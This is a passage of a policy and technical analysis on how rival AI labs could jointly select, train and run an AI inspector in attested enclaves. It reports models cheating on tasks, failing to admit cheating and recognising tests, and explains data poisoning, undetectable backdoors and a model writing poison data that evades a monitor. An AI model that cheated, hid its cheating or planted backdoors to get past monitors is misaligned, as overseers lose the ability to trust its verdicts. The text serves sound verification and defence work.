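*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave surveys about moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and prompting them in Chinese made only a slight difference. A Chinese lab that insisted on a Chinese inspector might therefore get one with largely American values. Answering a values survey is very different from judging a training run, so the labs should test for slant in the inspector's verdicts.

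They can borrow a measure from Martorell and colleagues. Give the inspector a set of mock cases twice, with the labs' names and countries swapped the second time. Let *b* be the number of cases in which the swap turns a pass into a fail, and *c* the number in which it turns a fail into a pass. The slant is

(*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*),

which is 0 if the changes cancel out and 1 or −1 if they all go the same way. If 12 verdicts get worse and 4 get better, the slant is 0.5. The labs should also look at *b* + *c*, because an inspector that changes its mind in 16 cases out of 20 is useless even if the changes cancel out.

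A candidate model needs a separate check for differences between languages. Martorell and colleagues found that individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others, and that the pattern differed from model to model. If Lab A writes its agent's instructions in English and Lab B in Chinese, the inspector could hold them to different standards even if it doesn't know where either lab is.

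### Inspectors that cut corners

Models also differ in how often they cheat on their tasks, for instance by satisfying an automatic check without doing the work. An inspector that did this might return "pass" without reading the agent's responses. Lab A could encourage this cheating by submitting extremely long, dull instructions.

Gray Swan also found large differences in how often models cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest in the comparison, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti.bg lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. If an inspection had 20 tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's scenarios, and the inspector's choice on each task were independent of the others, Astra would cheat at least once in 15% of inspections and Fable in 57%. Ordinary inspection tasks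 are probably less tempting.

The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench produced higher figures than Gray Swan's test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1% in Gray Swan's test, and 78% for Grok. Claude cheated much less than Grok in both tests, but the labs couldn't assume that either test's percentages would apply to their own inspections.

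General capability is a poor guide to honesty. The UK AI Security Institute attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the inspector whether it did its job properly isn't enough either, because the institute found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. A fixed program in the enclave could instead record which files the inspector opened and which mock requests it ran, and return "error" if it skipped any.

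A low score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of this than its predecessor. The labs could make their trials look exactly like real inspections, with the same plan, the same enclave and realistic agents, and not tell the inspector which inspections are real.

### Vetoes, draws and sealed tests

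Suppose the labs have seven acceptable candidates. They could take turns vetoing one until each has vetoed three and a single model is left. This works well if both labs know the candidates' weaknesses, because each can remove the models its rival could exploit.

Taking turns vetoing models works badly if one lab knows more than the other, because that lab can use its private research to influence the result. Suppose Lab A has secretly learned to fool two of the seven models, and Lab B has no idea which. A goes first and always vetoes a model it can't fool, while B vetoes at random. There is then a 62.5% chance that A can fool the last remaining model, compared with 29% if the labs had simply picked one at random.

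A random draw removes that influence, provided the draw is fair and comes late enough. The labs could do it as follows.

1. They agree on the pool and record a hash of each model's weights.
2. Each lab submits a hash of its own agent, which it can no longer change.
3. Each lab chooses a long random number and publishes its hash.
4. Both reveal their numbers, and a formula that combines them picks the inspector.

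Lab A has to prepare a disguise that works on every model in the pool because the agents are fixed before the draw. Neither lab can adjust its number to get the inspector it wants, since both numbers are fixed before either is revealed. A could still see B's number, work out the result and refuse to reveal its own, so the plan should count a refusal as a fail.

The labs can still manipulate the pool. If four models in a pool of ten are variants of one that Lab A knows how to fool, a random draw has a 40% chance of selecting one of them. The labs should count closely related models as a single entry. They should also keep weak models out, since the draw will sometimes select the worst one.

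The labs can test candidates to choose the best model instead of a random one, but whoever writes the tests can favour a candidate. Each lab can therefore write a set of test cases and publish its hash before either names candidates. The labs then reveal the cases and run every candidate on all of them. The published hashes stop a lab from rewriting its tests after seeing its rival's nominees.

However, Lab A knows its own tests and may have known from the start which model it would nominate. It could write cases that suit that model, or train the model on them. The simplest remedy is to score each lab's nominee only on the other lab's cases. Lab B might respond by writing cases that no model could pass, so the labs should also run a few agreed reference models and discard cases that all of them fail.

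The scoring itself may be flawed. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that leading models can score highly on tests without doing the intended task, even when they haven't been trained on those tests. They list eight recurring flaws in test design and built an automated tool to search for them. Once Labs A and B have opened the files, they could run such a tool on their cases before relying on the scores.

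### Why private tests spoil the evidence

After its nominee does well in the official tests, Lab A might report that it also tried the model on ten new cheating agents and that the model caught all ten. Lab B would then have to decide how much weight to give this result.

How much B can learn from a perfect test score depends on how many times A ran the test. An inspector that misses 20% of cheats has an 11% chance of catching ten out of ten, while one that misses 1% has a 90% chance. A perfect score on a single test is therefore about eight times as likely from the good inspector as from the poor one. But if A privately ran 20 such tests, with new agents each time, and showed B only the best result, even the poor inspector would have about a 90% chance of at least one perfect score, and B would learn almost nothing from seeing it.

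*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a general form of this problem. In its model, a sender who wants to persuade a receiver runs one public experiment. The sender can then run more in private, up to a maximum that only the sender knows, and disclose whichever results it likes. Every result it discloses is genuine.

In the paper's main example, the receiver chooses 0, 2 or 3, and the sender always wants a higher number. The receiver chooses 0 if the chance that the state of the world is good is below 1/3, 3 if it is above 2/3, and 2 in between. Suppose the public experiment leaves the chance at 1/2, so the receiver would choose 2. The sender can now privately learn the state. If it is good, the sender reveals it and the receiver chooses 3. If it is bad, the sender says nothing and hopes the receiver still chooses 2.

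A sensible receiver expects this and becomes more suspicious of silence. That hurts even a sender who had no chance to run another experiment, because the receiver can't tell it from one hiding a bad result. Dai and colleagues prove that the sender does worse in every equilibrium than if it could promise not to run any more experiments, provided that the receiver is uncertain enough about how many experiments were possible and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after its best public experiment.

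The problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of tests the sender can run. If it is five, the sender can run five and disclose them all, even if they are uninformative, and the receiver knows that nothing is missing. This supports giving the labs a fixed number of tests and recording every result. But Lab A has a large cluster and, if the candidate model is open, a copy of it, so Lab B doesn't know how many tests A could run privately.

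The labs could agree to ignore good results from outside the official tests. Bad results are harder to handle. Lab B would want to know about a real blind spot, but almost any model will fail somewhere, and Lab A could search through thousands of cases for one that makes B's nominee look bad. A reasonable compromise is to let either lab submit a failure it has found, then have both labs test the candidate on a fixed number of new cases of the same kind.

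None of this makes A disclose a weakness it would rather exploit. To guard against a hidden weakness, the labs have to rely on the late random draw or on using several inspectors at once.

### A panel of five

Suppose five models inspect each agent and a fixed program releases only the majority verdict. To control the result, someone has to compromise at least three of them. If each is compromised independently with probability 10%, the chance that three or more are is

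10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.86%. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four models out of five. A single inspector would have a 10% chance of being compromised, so the panel looks more than ten times as safe. It may be safer still, because three compromised models don't necessarily serve the same side.

The calculation assumes that the models on the panel are independent, which is hard to establish. Many developers train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a widespread belief that Chinese labs owe much of their progress to distilling Western models, though several of those labs deny it. Panel models from different countries could therefore share an ancestor.

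Suppose there is a 5% chance that such an ancestor has compromised all five. In the other 95% of cases, the earlier calculation applies, so the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8%. That is nearly seven times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the ancestor. Adding members barely helps, since a panel of nine would still have a 5.1% chance of a compromised majority. Replacing one or two members with unrelated models doesn't solve the problem either, because the ancestor's descendants still hold at least three votes. If the labs replace three members, the descendants hold only two, and a compromised majority needs at least one of the unrelated models as well. The total then falls to about 2.2%.

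The same reasoning applies to honest mistakes. Five inspectors that each miss 20% of cheats would together miss about 6% if their mistakes were independent, but Lab A will look for a disguise that fools them all. The choice of members also matters. In experiments by Awuni and colleagues, changing a panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families. Labs would therefore have as much reason to argue over a panel's third seat as over a single inspector.

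A panel is also expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for running it. Running five models of that size at once would require a small data centre. The labs could save money by using smaller models, but those would be easier to fool. They could also run the five in turn on the same machine, if they can wait longer for a verdict.

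## Training and vetting the inspector against planted biases

The model that Labs A and B choose will probably need further training before it can judge agents well. The labs would train it on examples of agents keeping and breaking similar deals, and each would worry about what its rival had planted in the examples. Lab A could plant a general bias that makes the inspector slightly favor A's agents, or a backdoor that changes the verdict only when a trigger appears. Both labs would also inherit any biases or backdoors the model had before this training.

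### Where a bias can get in

| Point of entry | Who could use it | What would help to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, mostly text from the web | Anyone whose text the developer collects | Very little, unless the developer releases the data |
| Fine-tuning data | Either lab, or a contractor who writes examples | Reading the examples |
| A parent model, whose outputs become training data | Whoever trained the parent | Repeating the work with an unrelated parent |
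| Training code | Either lab's programmers, or the AI agents that write code for them | Code review, and a second version by someone else |
| The random numbers that training uses | Whoever runs the training | Drawing the numbers jointly |
| The final weights | Whoever handles the file | Comparing hashes |

Swapping the final weights is the easiest attack to prevent, because the labs can compare hashes and the enclave can attest to the weights it loaded. Sabotaged code is harder to spot. A research round-up, *AI Safety at the Frontier, Paper Highlights of April 2026*, describes a test on 11 sabotaged codebases from AI safety research. The best AI reviewer had an AUROC of 0.77, meaning it would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI help did slightly worse than the best AI alone.

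### How little bad data it takes

Diluting a rival's bad examples with good ones doesn't work well, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added a few hundred poisoned documents to the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, though 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This backdoor only made the model write gibberish after a trigger, and subtly changing a verdict might take more documents.

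*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the labs' situation. Its models judge whether a request is harmful, a pass-or-fail decision like an inspector's. About 32 poisoned examples installed a reliable backdoor, whether the training set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. In a single trial on data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, a classifier trained with 32 poisoned examples let through 67 of 100 harmful requests that carried the trigger, and one trained with 128 let through all 100. Neither classifier did much worse on the standard tests, so Bowers and colleagues think a company would probably have deployed them. Human testers who kept adapting their attacks might have found more problems than the fixed tests did.

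The effect of poisoned data may sometimes depend on the share of bad examples rather than their number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a case in which 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Diluting the data might help against that kind of poison, but Lab B won't know which kind it is facing.

Lab B also can't rely on reading the examples, because harmful data can look innocent. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers acquired the trait. They call this subliminal learning, and it seems to require that both models start from the same base. According to Nature Asia's summary, the traits were simple and nobody yet understands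 the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small number of added weights. But the two labs might use LoRA themselves to save money. They should avoid training the inspector on text from any model with the same base, which could include Lab A's agent.

Automated screening has a similar weakness. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor like those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude, which could practise against the monitor and had to get past only one of several defences. Lab A could likewise practise against Lab B's screen if it knew in advance which one Lab B would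 use.

Even a perfect check of each lab's data could miss a problem that appears only when the labs combine their datasets. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German, and it never did. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and never without it. In a test with a harmful trait, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with the clean examples lets the model connect the behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general.

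Lab B's honest data could activate Lab A's poison, even if a trial model trained on A's data alone appeared normal. The labs should therefore train their trial models on the pooled data. In these experiments, the poisoned examples all shared a feature that the clean ones lacked, so it would also make sense to search for phrases that occur in only one lab's examples and test a trial model with them.

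### What ordinary tests can find

Suppose the inspector gives a biased verdict in 1% of cases, and the labs test it on 300 cases drawn at random. Each test has a 99% chance of missing the bias, so the chance that all 300 miss it is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or about 5%. To be equally confident of catching a bias that affects 0.1% of cases, the labs would need about 3,000 tests. This assumes that they can recognise a biased verdict when they see one, which requires cases with known right answers.

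A bias that occurs at random is not a great danger to the deal. If it affects 1% of cases, it raises the miss rate by at most one percentage point. That hardly matters when the labs can tolerate a miss rate of 45%, but when a lone cheat wins 100, they can tolerate only 1.8%, and the bias could use up more than half of that.

Lab A chooses which cases a backdoor affects. If the trigger is a sequence of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁴ possible triggers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take over 30 million years. The inspector could pass 300 or even 300,000 tests and still approve every cheating agent that Lab A submits.

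### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical test can detect. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans and wants to know whether the model has a backdoor. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

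If the bank can only send applications to the model and read its answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any model. Even with the original model for comparison, no efficient algorithm can find an application on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that digital signatures can't be forged in practice, as does most of the internet's security.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a bank with the weights and the training data can fail to detect tampering. Their proof for this case covers two fairly simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices, are too hard for any efficient algorithm. The company uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A large language model is far more complicated than either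 kind, so the theorem doesn't show that someone could do the same to an inspector, but it does mean that Lab B can't treat a thorough search of the weights as proof that they are clean.

The theory is more encouraging for backdoors that get in only through the labels on training examples, meaning the answers that the model learns to give. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, starts from the fact that every backdoor has a rule for what counts as a trigger. If training on labelled examples installs that rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too, so an attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models produced no backdoor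 that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Lab B would have none until something went wrong. The result also does not cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers, direct changes to the weights, or training inputs the attacker has optimised around a secret key. Labs that train an inspector together can control the random numbers and the weights, but Lab A still writes its own examples and could try to optimise them around a secret key.

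It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this works for some problems where the right answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For instance, if the right answers follow a linear formula *f*, a user can pick a random *r*, run the model on *x* + *r* and on *r*, and compute *f*(*x*) as *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*). The model then never receives *x*, or any trigger in it. Nobody knows of such a structure for judging whether an agent would start a training run.

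A rougher version is to alter the input and hope that the trigger no longer works. The 2022 paper analyses adding random noise, and warns that an attacker who knows what noise to expect can design a trigger to withstand it. The labs could have another model reword each agent's instructions before the inspector reads them. That would probably break a trigger that depended on exact wording, but it might also lose an important detail, and the labs would have to vet the second model too.

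### Training the inspector together

The labs could close several of these routes with a procedure like this.

1. They sign a recipe, which names the starting model, the training code, the settings and the rule for ordering the data.
2. Each lab prepares its examples and gives the other a hash of them. Only then do the labs choose the models that will screen the data, so that neither can practise against the screen.
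3. They exchange the examples. Each lab reads and screens the other's share, and both screen the pooled data and train small trial models on it.
4. Each lab may strike out a limited number of examples. The labs then record a hash of the final set.
5. They draw the random numbers together, in the same way as they might draw an inspector from a pool.
6. Both labs run the training on their own machines, and publish hashes of the weights at agreed points.
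7. If the final hashes match, the labs test the inspector and write its hash into the signed plan.

Deletions are limited because Lab A would like to remove any example that teaches the inspector to recognise A's favourite disguise. The labs draw the random numbers after fixing the data because Lab A could otherwise look for examples that have an unusual effect with those particular numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a similar joint draw as a defence against their own backdoor.

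Since each lab sees all the data, neither should contribute anything secret. That limits how good the examples can be. Lab A knows more than anyone about how its own agents might cheat, and it has a strong reason to keep that knowledge out of the training set.

The labs could save money by having Lab A do the training while Lab B re-runs a random sample of steps. This is much more likely to catch widespread tampering than a single change. If Lab B checks 1% of the steps in an 85,000-step run and Lab A tampered with 250 of them, B has a 92% chance of checking at least one of those. If A swapped the weights once, between two published checkpoints, the chance of catching it is only 1%. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that both labs should run all of it.

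### Making two runs match

Two untampered runs of the same training recipe usually give slightly different weights, because computers round their results and the rounded total depends on the order of addition. A machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The differences grow over a long run, and Lab B could not distinguish them from tampering by Lab A.

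*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) solved this for small models by calculating with extra digits and recording how the trainer rounded the results, which gave identical results on three types of graphics chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip carry out order-sensitive operations in the same order. The results are then the same to the last bit, so a single hash can show whether two runs agree.

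If they don't agree, Verde identifies which lab is at fault without anyone repeating the whole run. A referee compares the two labs' hashes at, say, 20 points and finds the first one that differs. Both labs re-run the stretch before it and publish hashes at 20 finer points, repeating this until they find the single step where their results first differ. Four rounds are enough for 85,000 steps, and the repeated work comes to under 6% of the original training. The referee then finds the first operation in that step where the labs had the same inputs but different outputs, and computes that operation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

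Arun and colleagues' method guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. That is a limitation for a general customer, because all the trainers might collude, but it suits Labs A and B very well. If Lab B has followed the recipe, it knows that one trainer was honest and doesn't need to trust anybody else.

The cost depends heavily on what one compares it with.

| Method | Task | Cost compared with ordinary training |
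|---|---|---|
| RepOps, in Arun and colleagues | Training a model with 1 billion parameters on one chip | 67% more time |
| RepOps, in Arun and colleagues | Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip | 126% more time |
| RepOps, in Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 chips | About 5 times as much |
| Cryptographic proof, according to Arun and colleagues | Any program | At least 10,000 times as much |

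The RepOps figures from *Verde* come from a high-precision number format on a single chip, where ordinary training is also slow. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a cluster and compared it with heavily optimised software. Both papers come from Gensyn, which makes RepOps. The OPEN-1B training run took 29.5 days, and anyone can replay any step of it on an ordinary computer. Partly because RepOps slows training, Gensyn used a tenth of the data that went into a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scores lower on standard tests. It is also much too small to inspect a leading lab's agent.

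If both labs can use identical chips, software and cluster layouts, they may not need RepOps. Ordinary deterministic settings make a run repeatable on the same equipment, and *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly train this way. These settings can reduce the speed of attention, one of the main operations in a language model, by up to 37.9%, although *DASH* recovers part of the loss.

The inspector's answers must also be reproducible, or the two labs could run the same test on the same weights and get different verdicts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes one method that made 1,000 repeated runs identical with a slowdown of about 61.5%, which later work reduced to about 34%. The paper concludes that exact reproducibility of large models is a tractable engineering problem. That seems right for a fine-tuned inspector, since even five times the compute would be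 small compared with the training runs the labs are negotiating about.

### Why a matching run can still be biased

If Lab A's examples contain a backdoor, both labs will train the same backdoor into the inspector, and their hashes will match. Reproducing the run proves only that the weights came from the agreed starting model, data, code and random numbers.

Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases, but say it lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present. This second claim seems too strong. An auditor can be certain which data was used in training, but the experiments on number sequences and on pooled data show how hard it is to tell from the data what a model will learn.

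The record is still valuable because a lab can use it to trace a backdoor months later. If Lab B discovers in the fourth month that a certain phrase always produces a pass, it can search the fixed data for the phrase and see which lab supplied the examples containing it. It can also rerun the training without those examples and check whether the effect disappears. Lab A would have to plant its backdoor in a file that carries its name and hope that nobody ever found the trigger. This is a stronger deterrent against a lab that values its reputation than against one that expects to win the race within six months.

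The starting model has no complete training record. Joint fine-tuning begins with any backdoors already in that model and may not remove them. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training. Pretraining an inspector jointly would give the labs a complete record, but they would have to pay for the kind of very large run the deal is meant to prevent.

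### Who inspects the inspector?

The labs would use AI models to screen the data, review the code and test the trained inspector, and any of those models could have the fault it is checking for. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic already uses Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents and assess the alignment of new models.

Ken Thompson described a version of this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was a compiler, a program that turns human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson's compiler secretly adds a backdoor whenever it compiles a computer's login program. It also recognises when it is compiling a new version of itself, and adds the same trick to that version. The trick then passes from each compiler to the next, even after someone deletes every trace of it from the source code.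 Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't entirely create yourself, however carefully you read the source.

David A. Wheeler later developed a check called diverse double-compiling, which uses the suspect compiler's source code and a second compiler from an unrelated developer.

1. Compile the suspect's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source says, though its machine code will look different from the suspect's.
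2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick and compiling is repeatable, the two files are identical, because programs that behave the same way made both from the same source. If the files match, the suspect compiler can contain a hidden trick only if the unrelated compiler contains the same one. The unrelated compiler can be slow or have other faults, as long as it compiles this one program correctly.

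A similar method could work for the inspector's training software. The recipe, data and random numbers correspond to the source code, and the weights to the machine code. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, so two labs that both used it would be trusting Gensyn. The labs could instead specify the exact order of every operation, each write their own software to that specification, and run the two versions on different makes of chip. If the weights matched, any sabotage would have to be in both versions. This needs no new science, though I expect it would be tedious for the engineers.

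A parent model is a harder case because no source code defines its correct output. Two parents would write different training examples, so the resulting inspectors would differ even if nobody had cheated. The labs can only compare verdicts. They could train two inspectors, each on examples from a different, unrelated parent, and give both the same cases. Different verdicts could be caused by a backdoor or by ordinary disagreement, and the verdicts may agree only because the cases didn't contain the trigger. The comparison is most useful during the real inspection, when Lab A has to use its trigger or give up the benefit of the backdoor, and the two inspectors then amount to a small panel. An unrelated parent should also block subliminal learning, although *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports a poisoning effect that works across different models.

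Wheeler's check also requires somebody to read the source code, which for a model corresponds to the training data. People can read a fine-tuning set. At a minute each, 33,000 examples would take 550 hours, or less than two weeks for a team of ten. Reading only a sample would be risky, because if 32 of the examples were poisoned, a random 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and the reader would still have to recognise it. OPEN-1B's pretraining data runs to 400 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 2,300 years to read without a break, so the labs would have to use models to read pretraining data.

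The regress is less severe for two rivals than for the public, because they don't have to agree on who checks the inspector. Each lab can screen it with models that the lab trained itself, on its own computers. Each lab needs to trust only its own tools, and a backdoor planted by one lab would have to get past tools that it has never seen. If both labs build on the same open model, they lose much of this protection.

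The labs could start from a model whose weights were public before they began to negotiate. Anyone who planted a backdoor in it would have had to foresee the deal or make the backdoor general enough to be useful in any deal. But the inspector would be older and weaker, and Lab A's agent might fool it even without a backdoor.

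## Running the inspector in attested hardware

Labs A and B have both tested the inspector, and the signed plan contains its hash. The real inspection will run on a computer that at least one of them doesn't control, so they need evidence that this computer runs the inspector they tested and that nobody can read the two agents during the inspection.

An enclave divides trust among several parties. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, and both from whoever controls the data. If Lab A hosts a machine with an Intel chip, A can switch the enclave off but shouldn't be able to see inside it.

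### From source code to signed verdict

The labs could follow these steps, which combine the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) with the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues.

1. Both labs read the source code of everything that will run in the enclave, including the program that loads the inspector and the filter on its answers. This rules out code that openly copies an agent's weights to the outside.
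2. Each lab builds the source into a runnable file on its own computers, and they compare hashes. This rules out additions that aren't in the source.
3. The host loads the file, and the chip measures it. If the host loads anything else, the measurement changes.
4. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private, and each lab sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and the random number. An old statement would have the wrong number, and an impostor can't replace the public key without spoiling the signature.
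5. Each lab checks the statement for itself. It also checks that the chip's firmware is up to date and that the enclave isn't in debug mode, which would let the host watch it work.
6. Each lab encrypts its agent so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave compares the files, including the inspector's weights, with the hashes in the plan and stops if any differ. The host can't read the files on the way in, and neither lab can substitute another agent or inspector.
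7. The enclave releases the verdict with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the inspector, the plan and the agents. The host therefore can't change a "fail" to a "pass", and a lab can't present an old verdict as a new one.
8. The enclave shuts down without having saved anything to disk, and the next run starts with empty memory. One run therefore can't leak into another.

Building the file twice is useful even when both labs have read the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only one party controls the build, the others can't be sure what it added. But many programs don't build identically on two machines. *Kettle* (2026) describes an alternative in which an enclave builds the file and signs a statement linking it to an exact version of the source.

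A valid statement can also describe a version of the software that is no longer safe. If the labs replace a loader because it has a flaw, Lab A could still load the old version, which both labs once approved, and exploit the flaw. The labs therefore have to be careful to delete the old version's measurement from their approved list.

An agent's weights are a very large file, so each lab would probably upload them encrypted beforehand, then release a short decryption key after checking the statement. A cloud company can store the key and release it automatically, but anyone who took over the lab's cloud account could then change the release rule. A lab that runs its own key server avoids this risk, but it has to write the checking software itself and get it right. Either way, the host can keep a copy of the encrypted weights after the enclave has erased its own, and could decrypt that copy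 if the key ever leaked.

An unfair inspector could still pass all of these checks because, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, points out, the hardware protects the environment and not the program inside it. Attestation is valuable because it lets the labs confirm, by comparing hashes, that the model they tested and vetted is the one that gave the verdict.

### A prototype and its costs

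Schnabl and colleagues built a working version of this protocol for safety tests. A company can first compress its model inside an enclave, which signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. A fresh enclave then receives the encrypted model from the company and the encrypted test from the auditor. It runs the test in a sandbox, a sealed compartment that stops malicious code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall score. A public log records the score with hashes of the model and the test. Finally, users can obtain proof that the model answering them is the one that received the score.

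The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in Amazon's enclaves. The researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, then repeated the tests without an enclave and on a graphics chip (GPU).

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
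| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger machine. By the paper's own prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. Most of that gap comes from running a language model on ordinary processors rather than from the enclave. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave.

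At 1.84 tokens per second, an inspector could write 10,000 tokens of reasoning in an hour and a half, compared with 23 days under cryptographic protection. But that speed is for Llama-3.1-8B, which is much too weak to judge a leading lab's agent. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a production system with suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Amazon both designed the enclaves and hosted the machines, so the prototype doesn't test the separation between host and chip maker that Labs A and B would want.

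### Larger models and GPUs

A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the labs have to extend the protected area to include it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. Some GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own enclave features. They decrypt data internally, turn off their debugging features and produce their own attestation. Alternatively, the processor's enclave can take exclusive control of an ordinary GPU, but then data travels between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this approach isn't fully secure. Rivals should insist on GPUs with their own enclaves, because the host controls the wiring between the chips.

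In one common arrangement, the processor's enclave decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. The labs then have to check attestations from both chips, and a weakness in either chip exposes everything.

A strong inspector won't fit on one GPU, and neither will the agents it has to run. If the inspector needs 64 chips, as one of Moonshot's large models does, the labs have to check all 64, since a single chip outside the protected area could leak the data passing through it. They also have to protect the connections between the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections out of their analysis, and Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that GPU enclaves did not support using several GPUs together. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is working on a related problem by adding "trusted I/O", which should protect traffic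 between an enclave and attached devices.

### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Schnabl and colleagues relied on encrypted memory to keep out attackers with physical access to the machine, which now looks too optimistic for Intel and AMD chips. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers using a custom module that cost less than 50 euros. That October, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, which works on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and that the attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, which relies on a processor enclave. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, reports that the team forged an attestation statement with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's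 highest level of trust.

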